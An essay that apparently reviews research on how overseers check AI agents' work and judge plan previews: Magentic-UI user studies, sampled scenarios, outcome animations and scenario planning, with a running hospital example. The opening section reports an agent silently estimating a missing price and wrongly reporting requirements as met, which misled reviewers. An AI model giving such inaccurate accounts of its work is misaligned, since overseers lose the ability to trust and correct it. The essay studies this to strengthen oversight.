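The closest evidence about AI agents comes from three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Their agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and records its steps in text and screenshots.

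Participants in the first study gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. The agent failed in one of nine completed attempts to add a pizza to an online basket, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the ten failed aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three found the right answer. Participants had a full record of every step, but most found it wordy or repetitive. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and trusted it anyway.

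For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" display gave a short justification of the answer with links to screenshots. A "specification" display listed what a correct answer required and which assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct, and could also say they had too little information. They still had access to the full record.

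| Display | Right about wrong answers | Right about correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each percentage for wrong answers is based on only 23 judgements, so the flowchart's 39% is 9 correct judgements and the specification's 65% is 15. The displays were also used with different tasks, and the specification's tasks may have been easier to judge. Participants spent the most time with the specification and went back to the full record most often when using it, which could explain part of its advantage.

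The most common reason participants gave for accepting wrong answers was that the agent's steps seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A flowchart can easily give this impression because it shows that the agent visited a suitable website, but not that it misread the page. The mere presence of evidence reassured other participants. One who preferred the specification said it was the only display that showed what the agent had failed to find.

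Participants ranked the full record best of the four for checking answers because of its detail, but liked it least overall. The study didn't test the full record on its own, so we don't know whether they were right about its usefulness. In the first study, having the full record did not prevent serious mistakes.

The third study's new display combined the specification with the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshot. Half the answers were wrong, and the display made participants more confident about the wrong answers they accepted. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one, but a study this small could produce this difference by chance.

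Accuracy was about the same with both displays. The researchers had designed the new display to expose errors, but the averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either one. The small difference in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants rejected when they used the old display.

The table shows participants' average confidence, out of 7, in the answers they accepted.

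| Accepted answer | Confidence with ordinary record | Confidence with new display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Wrong | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the ordinary record, people were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the correct ones. A manager could have used that doubt to decide which answers to check again. With the new display, people were about as sure of the wrong answers they accepted as of the correct ones, so their confidence no longer showed which answers to check. Given the size of the study, the increase in confidence for wrong answers could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large, but it is the clearest difference between the two displays.

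The green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed. The researchers based them on the agent's own record, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. At the hospital, an overseer could confirm that the costs in the preview add up and become more confident about the whole plan, including the billing link.

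The participants in these studies checked finished work rather than judging future plans. They could find a wrong aquarium price, for example, by opening the web page. Many redid the task themselves. An overseer can't do that with a nine-month plan, so errors in a preview's predictions are probably harder to catch.

The habit of trusting a reasonable process could also be a bigger problem when people review a plan. A reviewer of finished work can compare the process with the result. Before the hospital starts its move, a reviewer can see almost nothing but the process, and twelve sensible steps in a sensible order would look much the same whether the move was going to finish in month nine or month fourteen.

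## Sampled scenarios: learning the odds from concrete cases

The head of outpatient services can't tell from the plan's steps how often the move would finish late, but can estimate it from a set of sampled scenarios if the planner draws them correctly.

### Drawing the runs

To produce sampled scenarios, a world model has to give probabilities instead of a single prediction. Suppose the hospital's model gives a 20% chance that the clean-up in step 2 leaves many duplicate records. Copying the appointments in step 5 has a 40% chance of going wrong if it does, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The computer uses one random number to decide whether many duplicates remain and another to decide how step 5 goes, given that result. It continues this way through step 12 to complete one run, then starts again from step 1 with new random numbers.

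A language model can also act as the world model by writing what happens after each step, but it has to start each run without seeing the others. If an agent writes twenty scenarios in one reply, the earlier ones influence the later ones, and the agent may vary them for contrast. The share of scenarios that finish late then doesn't estimate the probability of finishing late. Such a set is closer to constructed scenarios, which planners design deliberately.

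The average of many runs can hide how much they differ. If half the runs finish in month 8 and half in month 14, the average is month 11, although no run finishes then. An overseer who sees the separate runs will notice that the hospital should prepare for either a short move or a long one.

A set of runs also shows which problems occur together. In 100 runs of the model above, duplicates would remain in about 20, copying would go wrong in about 12, and both would happen in about 8. If the two problems were unrelated, they would coincide in only two or three runs. A summary that gives only the separate risks of 20% and 12% omits this overlap, which matters because a hospital that could cope with either problem alone might not cope with both at once.

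Counting runs also makes it hard to break the conjunction rule, because the count of late finishes already includes those with a failed billing link.

### Animated outcomes

In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) tested whether people can read probabilities from a series of random draws. They recruited 288 people online and showed them measurements of chemicals in vials of seawater. A third saw an average with an error bar that covered 95% of the vials. Another third saw a violin plot, a shape that is wider where values are more common. The rest saw an animation that showed the measurements from one vial at a time, changing every 0.4 seconds.

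Participants estimated, for example, how often a vial contained more of chemical B than chemical A. The table shows the average distance, in percentage points, between their estimates and the correct answer.

| Question | Right answer | Animation | Violin plot | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is B above A? (much overlap) | 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 |
| Is B above A? (less overlap) | 76% | 13 | 35 | 42 |
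| Is B above A? (little overlap) | 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| Is B above A? (A and B rise and fall together) | 85% | 10 | 63 | 60 |
| Is B above both A and C? | 66% | 14 | 37 | 36 |

People who saw error bars or violin plots did worse on the first four questions than if they had answered 50% to each. Their answers were wrong by more than 40 points on average, compared with 29 for answering 50% every time.

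The fourth question shows why dependence matters. The averages of A and B were 5 units apart, with the same spread as in the first question. But when A was high in a vial, B was usually high too, so B was above A in 85% of vials instead of 59%. Of the three displays, only the animation showed this relationship.

A similar question for the hospital is whether callers will wait longer with the new booking system than with the old one. A bad flu season would lengthen the queue under either system, so the two ranges of waiting times may overlap a lot. If each run includes both systems in the same winter, the overseer can count how often the new one has the shorter queue. That might be nearly every run, even though the ranges overlap.

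But when values varied widely, people estimated the average of a single chemical less accurately from the animation than from the other displays. Hullman and colleagues also point out that the easiest way to answer a specific question is to display the answer. The hospital could state that the new system has the shorter queue in 85% of runs. Showing separate outcomes is more useful when the planner doesn't know which question the overseer will ask.

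Participants typically watched about 90 frames per question, which took 36 seconds. Nobody could read 90 written scenarios in that time. For the hospital, an animation of this kind would have to show something as simple as the finishing month or the length of the queue.

### Fifty possible buses

Reading a probability correctly doesn't guarantee a good decision. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) had 408 people use a bus app to decide when to go to the stop. Each person made up to 40 decisions with one of ten displays. In one version, they earned coins for each minute they spent watching television at home or having brunch with friends, and lost coins for each minute they waited at the stop. After each decision, the computer drew the bus's arrival time at random and showed them the result.

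One display had 50 dots along a timeline, each standing for a 2% chance of the bus arriving at about that time. A person could find the chance of missing the bus by counting the dots to the left of their planned arrival time. People using this display earned an average of 97% of the best possible expected payoff, 5 percentage points more than with a single predicted time. Their decisions were also more consistent.

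The researchers spaced the dots so that each represented an equal share of the probability, which avoids the chance error of a small random sample. A planner could do the same with the hospital's finishing dates by running the model thousands of times and choosing 20 dates that divide the results evenly. This works for one quantity at a time, so it wouldn't show whether the runs that finish late are also the ones with missed reminders.

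The researchers showed some people a written probability, such as the chance that the bus would arrive at a given time or later. Messages based on a 60% or 99% chance worked nearly as well as a display with 20 dots, but those based on an 85% chance were little better than no probability at all. Fernandes and colleagues think a single figure can't be adapted to different costs. The hospital would have the same problem with "a 70% chance of finishing by month nine" if its contract for the old system ran until month ten. An overseer with a 20-dot display could count the dots after month ten.

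The dots seem to have helped more by making the relevant probability easy to find than by showing separate cases. A curve showing the chance, at each moment, that the bus had yet to arrive worked almost as well, though it showed no separate cases. A curve showing which arrival times were most likely did worse, even though it was based on the same probabilities.

People using the best displays improved by about 5 percentage points as they practised. They saw the result of each decision within seconds, whereas the hospital's overseer will see one result in nine months. The first few decisions in the experiment are therefore a better guide to the overseer's situation than the last few.

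### Simulated experience and description

Psychologists call learning from a series of simulated outcomes "simulated experience" and contrast it with description, in which people read the probabilities. In *Experiencing simulated outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer (2010) gave people with different levels of statistical training seven well-known probability problems, which they answered with and without the chance to watch simulated outcomes one after another. In a second experiment, people used the results of a statistical analysis to make investment decisions. In both experiments, even people without statistical training answered accurately after seeing the outcomes, and many preferred learning this way.

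Suppose 10% of the hospital's billing links are faulty, and a test flags 80% of the faulty links but also 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 simulated links, the test would flag about 26, and only 8 of those would be faulty, so a flagged link has about a 31% chance of being faulty. Many people would think it is probably faulty, but someone who watches the simulated cases can estimate the chance by counting, without knowing the formula.

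The published version, Hogarth and Soyer (2011), is titled *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes: Kind Experience versus Nontransparent Description*. It therefore compared helpful experience with descriptions that people found hard to use. A clear description might work just as well as experience.

Studies of health information support this. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher, 2024) reviewed 24 studies of moving or interactive displays. Some of the displays simulated experience, for instance with a slide show of people with and without a disease or a dial that patients could spin. These displays did not improve knowledge or recall compared with still pictures. They sometimes did better than numbers alone, but the benefit could have come from having any picture.

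Participants in Hullman and colleagues' study did better with animation than with still displays because the still displays required a difficult calculation. Many health graphics already show the answer, for example by colouring 10 figures out of 100. The hospital may therefore not need to animate its scenarios. A still page that briefly describes twenty outcomes and counts the late ones could work equally well.

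Simulated experience can also affect behaviour without making people's estimates more accurate. In *Educating Pharmacists on the Risks of Strong Opioids*, Wegwarth, Wind and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 300 German pharmacists to a table of benefits and harms or an interactive simulation of the same outcomes over time. Before and after, the pharmacists estimated how many of every 100 patients have less pain with long-term use of strong opioids. The correct answer was 41. The average estimate fell from about 84 in both groups to 67 with the table and 73 with the simulation.

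Nine months later, pharmacists who had used the simulation reported a greater change in how they advised patients. The result is tentative because only 133 pharmacists took part in the follow-up and they described their own behaviour. If it is right, the preview that most affects an overseer's decision may not be the one that gives the best idea of the odds.

### Simulated returns and investors' choices

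In *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience* (2015), Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger studied how drawing random returns affects the risks people take. In their main experiment, 105 students read about the yearly returns of a stock index and chose one of five investments. The safest paid a fixed return, the riskiest followed the index, and the other three limited the possible loss. The students then drew 30 random returns from the index and 20 for each investment, and chose again. One of their two choices determined part of their payment.

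After drawing the 30 index returns, 35% of the students chose a riskier investment and 16% chose a safer one. The draws also changed their estimates of the odds. The table gives the median estimates before and after.

| Return over one year | True chance | Before the draws | After the draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 23.3% | 35% | 25% |
| Loss of more than 10% | 16.7% | 20% | 15% |
| Loss of more than 20% | 9.4% | 10% | 5% |
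| Gain of more than 10% | 50.2% | 23% | 30% |
| Gain of more than 20% | 25.6% | 10% | 15% |

Most of these estimates moved closer to the truth. The students had expected too many losses and too few gains, so taking more risk was partly a sensible correction. But their median estimate for the worst losses, which had been about right, fell to roughly half the true figure. The average error for these losses still shrank, because fewer students gave extreme answers.

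Bradbury and colleagues repeated the experiment after adding a detailed probability chart to the description. Of the 80 students who saw it, 38% chose a riskier investment after they sampled returns and 11% chose a safer one. The chart already showed the full range of returns, so a lack of information can't explain the change. When another group sampled returns first, reading the description afterward caused no clear shift in either direction.

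The researchers later tested a broader group of 551 people in Germany (Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger, 2016, *Do Risk Simulations Lead to Persistently Better Investment Decisions?*). People who had seen simulated outcomes put 51.6% of their money into the risky asset, compared with 43.8% for people who had seen a description with a chart. Participants could then change their investments on each of 14 days, each representing half a year. As results came in, the description group gradually took more risk and reached a similar level.

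Simulated outcomes therefore seem to have given investors some of the experience they would otherwise have gained from real results. This could be valuable to an overseer, who can't try the move several times before approving it. But greater willingness to take a risk isn't always an improvement. If the hospital's overseer already underestimates the danger to patients, reading twenty mostly successful runs could make the decision worse.

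Some people in the 2016 experiment saw how their wealth might rise and fall on the way to each final amount. They put 49.8% into the risky asset, which was not clearly different from the share chosen by people who saw only the final amounts. Showing the path to each outcome thus had little effect on the decision, though the hospital might have other reasons to include it, such as finding out when the queues would be longest.

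### How many runs are enough?

Six late finishes in the hospital's twenty runs give only a rough estimate of the model's probability. Hullman and colleagues give the usual formula for the standard deviation of an estimated probability, where p is the true probability in the model and n is the number of draws:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If the true chance of a late finish is 30%, the share of late finishes in 20 runs has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The share would fall between about 10% and 50% in roughly 95 of every 100 sets of 20 runs. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

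Twenty runs are much less useful for a rare disaster, because they may not include one at all. If each run has a probability p of containing the disaster, it has a probability 1 − p of not containing it. The runs are independent, so the chance that all n of them miss it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the model gives a 1% chance that the hospital permanently loses some appointments when it switches off the old system. An overseer who looks at twenty runs would then have an 82% chance (0.99^20) of never seeing this happen.

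| Chance of the event in one run | Seen in 20 runs | Seen in 60 runs | Seen in 300 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 26% | 2,995 |

The same formula shows how likely an outcome could still be when it appears in none of the runs. If 60 runs contain no lost appointments, the true chance of one in the model could still be about 5%, because an event with that probability would be absent from 60 runs about 5% of the time. For larger sets, dividing 3 by the number of runs closely approximates this upper limit. After 300 runs with no lost appointments, it is about 1%.

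The overseer doesn't have to read all these runs. A computer can draw 10,000 and report in one sentence what percentage ended in disaster, while the overseer reads twenty. The preview should then make clear that the percentage comes from the 10,000 runs, not the twenty shown.

### The gap between description and experience

People often treat a rare event differently depending on whether they read its probability or learned it from a sample. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev showed this in 2004 with simple gambles. Some people read the possible payments and their probabilities, while others drew outcomes until they felt ready to choose. Those who read the probabilities tended to choose as if they gave rare outcomes too much weight, while those who sampled tended to choose as if they gave them too little. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

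Small samples can lead people to underestimate the chance of a rare event even if they remember and use everything they see. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and each person takes ten draws. On average, the event will appear once. But 35% of people will never see it, and only 26% will see it twice or more, so more people will underestimate its chance than overestimate it.

People who can choose when to stop usually take few draws. According to Bradbury and colleagues, participants in an earlier investment experiment, reported in *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays*, took an average of 14.5 draws before a computer showed them the rest. With that many draws, a person would miss an outcome with a 5% chance almost half the time.

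Researchers disagree about whether this sampling error explains the whole gap. If it does, people who see a representative sample should choose the same way as people who read the odds. *Incorporating conflicting descriptions into decisions from experience* (2016) notes that several studies have found no difference between the two groups. But *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice* (Hau, Pleskac and colleagues, 2008) found that a smaller gap remained even when people drew large samples.

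The investment experiment also suggests that sampling error isn't the whole explanation. With 30 draws, each with a 9.4% chance of a loss above 20%, only about 21% of students would see such a loss once or not at all. Yet at least half estimated its chance at 5% or less, so many must have seen it more often than their answers implied. They may have forgotten some large losses or paid more attention to how often they lost than to how much.

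A broader reason for caution is that people learn easily from events they experience but struggle to learn from events that could have happened and didn't (Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga, 2018, *Experience and description*). An overseer who reads twenty runs without any lost appointments may feel that the risk of losing one has been dealt with, although the runs contain almost no information about it.

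It therefore seems safer to show the runs and also state the probability of a rare disaster. The stated probability makes up for the small sample, and the runs help with more common outcomes. Using both may not fully solve the problem, since Bradbury and colleagues' students had read about the odds before their draws and still came to underestimate the largest losses.

### Drawing more cases from the bad tail

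A planner can help the overseer see a rare disaster by sampling it more often than it would naturally occur, which statisticians call importance sampling. In the hospital's case, the computer could include lost appointments in half the runs, even though the model gives them a 1% chance. The overseer would then have ten examples to study, and might notice that in eight of them nobody had tested the backup.

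Each run then needs a weight to correct for how often the computer drew it:

w = p / q

Here p is the probability of that kind of run in the world model, and q is the probability the computer used when drawing it. For a run with lost appointments, w is 0.01 / 0.5, or 0.02, so it counts as a fiftieth of a run. For any other run, w is 0.99 / 0.5, or 1.98, so it counts as almost two runs.

Without the weights, the overseer would count ten disasters in twenty runs and conclude that the chance was 50%. An unweighted average would also be wrong. If 200 patients miss an appointment in an ordinary run and 5,000 do in a disaster, the unweighted average of the twenty runs is 2,600. The model's prediction is the weighted average, which is 248.

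The extra disasters also leave room for fewer ordinary runs, and ten ordinary runs give a less precise idea of how often the move finishes late than twenty would. People may not use the weights even if the preview states them. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment with engineers and lawyers, people ignored the odds they had been told after reading one uninformative description. Ten vivid accounts of missing appointments could easily have a stronger effect.

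Showing the two kinds of run separately would probably help. The preview could start with twenty ordinary draws, so that the overseer can count them, and then show a group of disasters under a heading such as "about 1 run in 100 ends like this". No experiment described here has tested this arrangement, but the overseer wouldn't have to weight the runs mentally. If the planner picks runs for other reasons, such as making the plan look good, and doesn't disclose how it picked them, no reader can work out the weights.

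### More runs from a wrong model

All the percentages so far describe the world model, which may not resemble the hospital. Suppose the model gives a 10% chance of a late finish and the true chance is 30%. The expected squared error of an estimate from n runs has two parts:

E² = p(1 − p) / n + (p − r)²

Here p is the chance in the model and r is the true chance. More runs shrink the first part but don't affect the second. The typical error (the square root of E²) is 21.1 percentage points with 20 runs, 20.2 with 100, and 20.0 with 10,000. The extra runs make the estimate more stable, but it settles near p rather than r.

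The model may leave out some events. If it doesn't include the possibility that the software supplier goes bankrupt, no bankruptcy will appear even in a million runs. Importance sampling can't help, because it only draws more often from runs the model can already produce. A wrong input can also distort every run. If a booking takes nine minutes but the model uses six, the queue at the eye clinic will be too short in every run, however much the runs differ in other ways.

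The experiments on simulated experience couldn't reveal this problem because their models' odds were correct. Fernandes and colleagues drew each bus's arrival from the same probabilities they displayed, and Bradbury and colleagues drew the students' payments from the returns they had simulated. The results show that people can learn a model's odds from its outcomes, but not that they would notice if the odds were wrong.

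A large number of runs could even add to the overseer's false confidence. "Late in 1,012 of 10,000 runs" looks more precise than "late in about one run in ten", but both come from the same assumptions. The planner can test those assumptions by changing them and running the model again. If the chance of a late finish rises from 10% to 45% when the planner sets the booking time to nine minutes, the overseer will learn more from timing a few real bookings than from another 10,000 runs.

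The overseer can also compare the model's runs with past projects. If half of similar hospital moves finished late but only a tenth of the model's runs do, the hospital may have an unusually good plan, or the model may have left out whatever delayed the others. The overseer should ask the planner to explain the difference before relying on the 10% figure.

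## What scenario planning does to judgement

A person can write a scenario in which the software supplier goes bankrupt, even if a world model leaves that out. Government agencies in the United States and France began writing such scenarios in the 1950s, for policies whose effects would last decades, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). The oil company Royal Dutch Shell followed in the late 1960s, and its success in handling the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973 drew other companies to the method.

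### How planners construct a few futures

One standard method starts with two major uncertainties. The planner treats each as an axis with two ends and writes a story for each of the four combinations. Mitchell and Falk, two professors of defence studies, use American hostility towards Canada as one axis and Canada's commitment to its own survival as the other. In one of the four stories, both are low and the two countries carry on as usual.

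For the hospital, one axis could be whether the software supplier is reliable, and the other whether patients accept booking through the website. The planner would then write about a smooth move, a move with a failing supplier, a move that patients resist, and a move with both problems.

Planners usually don't assign probabilities to scenarios. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand*, describe scenarios as accounts of plausible futures rather than forecasts, meant to make people aware of how uncertain the future is. Assigning probabilities is also difficult in practice, because four detailed scenarios don't cover everything that could happen, so their probabilities wouldn't add up to 100%.

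Some combinations can be much more likely than others. Suppose the supplier has a 10% chance of proving unreliable, patients have a 30% chance of resisting the website, and the two are independent. There is then a 63% chance of a smooth move, 27% of resistance alone, 7% of supplier trouble alone, and 3% of both. Each combination still gets one of the four stories, so someone who treated the stories as a random sample would put the chance of supplier trouble at 50%.

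### Wider ranges and higher confidence

Advocates hope that scenarios will cure overconfidence, which can be expensive. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes an American manufacturer whose staff predicted sales of 23 to 35 units a day. The company designed a highly automated factory for that range. A recession then pushed sales well below 23, and the factory made enormous losses.

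In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker tested whether scenarios lead people to give wider ranges when they estimate quantities. MBA students chose business issues and gave a best estimate and a range for related quantities, such as a company's profit margin or market share. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. Schoemaker explains this as one bias offsetting another. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, but a detailed story makes an unusual future seem likelier than it is, as in the conjunction fallacy, so they widen their ranges.

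If scenarios work that way, the two errors may not be the same size, and a range could become too wide. The experiments also had no control group, so some students might have widened their ranges only because they thought about the question again.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, asked 186 people to forecast a quantity such as the world's population or Chicago's murder rate over the next 50 years. Some read one scenario about the quantity, some read two, and a control group read none. People who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than the control group, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were just as confident as those who read one.

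Kuhn and Sniezek measured people's uncertainty about the quantity separately from their confidence in the forecast. The number and type of scenarios did affect this uncertainty, so the two experiments may not contradict each other. Someone can accept that murders might rise or fall a lot and still feel better informed about the forecast. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the difference could also come from the control group or from Schoemaker's students knowing more about their subject.

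Other experiments have also found that scenarios make people more confident. Goodwin and colleagues describe one in which Schnaars and Topol gave people optimistic, pessimistic and middling scenarios along with past figures. People became more confident in their forecasts, but the forecasts were no more accurate. Önkal and colleagues later found that scenarios raised confidence even when people gave their forecasts as ranges. An overseer who reads four scenarios for the hospital could therefore feel well prepared without having a better idea of which one to expect.

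### Tetlock's foxes and hedgehogs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting forecasts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He gathered 82,361 forecasts from 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). Tetlock divided these experts into "hedgehogs", who interpret the world through one favourite theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and tolerate uncertainty better. Foxes usually made more accurate forecasts, though neither group beat simple statistical rules.

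The foxes' openness became a weakness when they worked through scenarios. Econlib (2006) describes exercises in which Tetlock had experts imagine ways that Canada might break up and possible futures for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%, although the total can't exceed 100% when only one outcome can happen. Support theory predicts this kind of inflation when people judge specific possibilities one by one.

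The most affected experts were foxes who specialised in the subject. According to LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book of the same name, the effect was also stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and it grew as the scenarios became more detailed. Specialists presumably know enough to make an odd story convincing, and foxes are more willing to entertain it than hedgehogs, who tended to dismiss it.

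Correcting the total doesn't undo the damage. When Tetlock confronted the experts with their error, hedgehogs tended to return to the probabilities they had given before the exercise. Foxes tended to keep the proportions that the exercise had produced. Suppose the hospital's overseer starts with these beliefs about when the move will finish, and then reads a scenario for each outcome:

| Outcome | Before the scenarios | After the scenarios | After rescaling to 100% |
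|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 70% | 75% | 47% |
| One or two months late | 15% | 35% | 22% |
| Three or more months late | 10% | 28% | 18% |
| Never | 5% | 20% | 13% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

The overseer's figures add up again, but the estimated chance of finishing on time has fallen from 70% to 47%, even though the overseer has learned nothing new about the hospital.

It is less clear how much the exercises harmed accuracy. Econlib reports that experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, while LeCompte calls the evidence of lost accuracy limited. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made a break-up seem more likely would make forecasts look less accurate. The same exercise might have improved forecasts made in 1990 about the Soviet Union, which broke up the next year. The impossible probability totals are stronger evidence of a problem, because they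 are wrong whatever happens.

Jason Collins' *Better forecasting* describes a later project that trained forecasters in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development, for less than an hour a year. The scenario training covered best and worst cases, hidden assumptions and the forces behind events, and also taught people that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. Collins considers the project a rare case in which teaching people about their biases worked. However, these forecasters learned a general method for many questions, whereas an overseer may read one set of scenarios about one plan.

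### Experts judging real investments

Phadnis and colleagues studied experts including company owners, transport executives and government planners. Public agencies wanted these experts' advice on real investments in freight transport over the next 30 years, so the experts were closer to approving a plan than students and political forecasters, who don't have to approve anything.

Phadnis and colleagues held three one-day workshops, each with three or four scenarios. They assigned experts to scenarios at random, balancing the backgrounds in each group. Each expert read a detailed account of one future, watched a video about it, discussed it with the group and judged how useful each investment would be in that future. In the afternoon, all the groups met, watched the videos of the other scenarios and compared their votes. The experts gave their own recommendations before seeing any scenario,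 after working with one, and after seeing them all.

| Host of the workshop | What experts judged | Judgements compared | Change after all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| State transport department | 16 investments | 343 | 55% of judgements changed, with no clear change in overall confidence |
| Ocean port | 15 investments | 285 | 69% of judgements changed, and average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4% |
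| Federal transport agency | Strategies for 13 types of infrastructure | 351 | The share favouring the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50% |

Average confidence stayed level, but many individual opinions changed. In the state workshop, for example, the share of judgements favouring an investment fell from 80% to 73%.

The scenario an expert worked with in the morning seems to have influenced which way their opinion changed. At the port, when experts changed their minds about an investment their group had found useful in its scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time. For investments the group had found wasteful, they became more favourable only 31% of the time. Some of this agreement was inevitable, because the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful. Still, an overseer who reads about only one future may approve a plan largely because it suits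 that future.

Seeing several futures may not prevent this either. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how managers at the delivery company UPS considered four scenarios. One, a deregulated global market called "Brave New World", convinced the managers to make an acquisition and invest in retail locations.

In the first two workshops, reading one scenario changed about 36% of the judgements that experts had been most certain of, compared with more than 70% of their other judgements. Part of this difference comes from the rating scale, because someone who already fully supports an investment can't move any higher. Even so, a head of outpatient services who has privately decided to approve a plan may gain little from reading scenarios.

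The workshops had no control group, so the changes may partly reflect a day of discussion with colleagues, or people's ordinary inconsistency when they answer the same question twice. No one can yet know whether the new recommendations were better, because the investments are meant to serve the next 30 years.

An experiment with 252 graduate management students supports scenario planning more directly. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports that the method reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. An overseer with this bias might approve a plan when told that 94% of patients will keep their appointments, but reject it when told that 6% will miss them. Meissner and Wulf also found that scenario planning improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, Phadnis and colleagues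 point out that the students rated this quality themselves, so the ratings may partly reflect how much they liked the method.

### Best and worst cases

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal could check their participants' forecasts and decisions against the true odds because they had generated the sales data themselves. They gave 68 business students 20 weeks of past sales figures for six phones and tablets, in which demand for every product varied randomly around 125 units with no trend. The students forecast the next week's demand, stated how sure they were of being within 5%, and divided a production capacity of 750 units among the products.

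One group saw only the sales figures. A second group also read a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario for each product, and a third read strongly worded versions. The optimistic scenario for one phone mentioned good reviews and a fair price, and the pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

| Scenarios | Students | Average forecast error | Average chance of meeting demand | Expected total sales |
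|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 16.9 units | 44.9% | 665 units |
| Mild | 23 | 24.3 units | 42.2% | 628 units |
| Strong | 22 | 23.4 units | 42.6% | 643 units |

Students with scenarios made larger errors and worse production decisions than students without them, and were just as overconfident. Nearly all the students, with or without scenarios, underestimated how much demand varied. Yet those who read the scenarios rated them useful for forecasting, with averages of 4.38 and 4.25 out of 5.

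The harm seems to have come from how students combined the scenarios with the latest sales figure. Even without scenarios, students expected too much demand when last week's sales were above average, and scenarios strengthened this tendency. In the statistical model for the steadier products, sales 10 units above average raised the forecast by about 11 units without scenarios and 15 with them. Goodwin and colleagues conclude that students believed the scenario that fitted the latest figure and discounted the other one. When the researchers replaced the students' forecasts with a computer program's and kept the rest of each decision the same, the groups no longer differed clearly.

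A successful pilot at the hospital could make the optimistic scenario seem right and the pessimistic one irrelevant, even if the two pilot clinics had just been lucky. Goodwin and colleagues also cite research by Newby-Clark and colleagues, which found that people predicting how long tasks would take concentrated on optimistic scenarios and disregarded pessimistic ones. People judging the hospital's nine-month deadline could make the same mistake.

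This experiment was a hard test for scenarios, because the right response was to ignore them. A real supplier dispute would affect sales, so someone who read about it should change their forecast. The students also predicted the next week, whereas scenario planners usually look years ahead. The result shows that a balanced pair of stories doesn't necessarily lead to a balanced judgement, but not that scenarios containing real information would do harm.

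*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two more experiments on how people use opposing scenarios, this time for product demand and a stock market index. People forecast what would happen if a given scenario came true, and some of them had also seen the opposite scenario. Seeing it changed their forecasts, although it should have made no difference because it described a different future. So if the hospital's overseer wants to know how long callers would wait if the supplier failed, the answer may depend on how optimistic the other scenario is.

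### Preparation as the purpose

Many scenario planners would object that these experiments test the wrong thing. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) presents scenarios as a way to avoid surprise and prepare for several plausible futures, including unlikely ones. Advocates cited in *Scenario planning as organizational intervention* say scenarios also help organisations learn, question their assumptions and find better options. A manager at Shell described planning there as changing minds rather than making plans. A story about a failing supplier is useful if it leads the hospital to keep a copy of its appointments, even if the supplier never fails.

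This is a fair objection to judging a scenario by whether it comes true. It also fits the third freight workshop, where experts moved towards more flexible strategies after seeing several futures. But half of their recommendations still favoured the least flexible strategy, and the questionnaire had identified the flexible strategies. Scenarios may also help people learn from the past. LeCompte reports that when Tetlock's experts worked through scenarios about past conditions, they remembered their old forecasts more accurately, which reduced hindsight bias.

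There is less evidence that preparation improves outcomes. Phadnis and colleagues mention a study in which firms that used scenario planning grew faster and had higher profits, but this may be because stronger firms are more likely to use it. The book *Scenario thinking* challenges the idea that scenarios overcome biases and lead to better strategic decisions. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of prediction methods, separates scenarios from forecasts by trained people and finds robust evidence for the forecasts.

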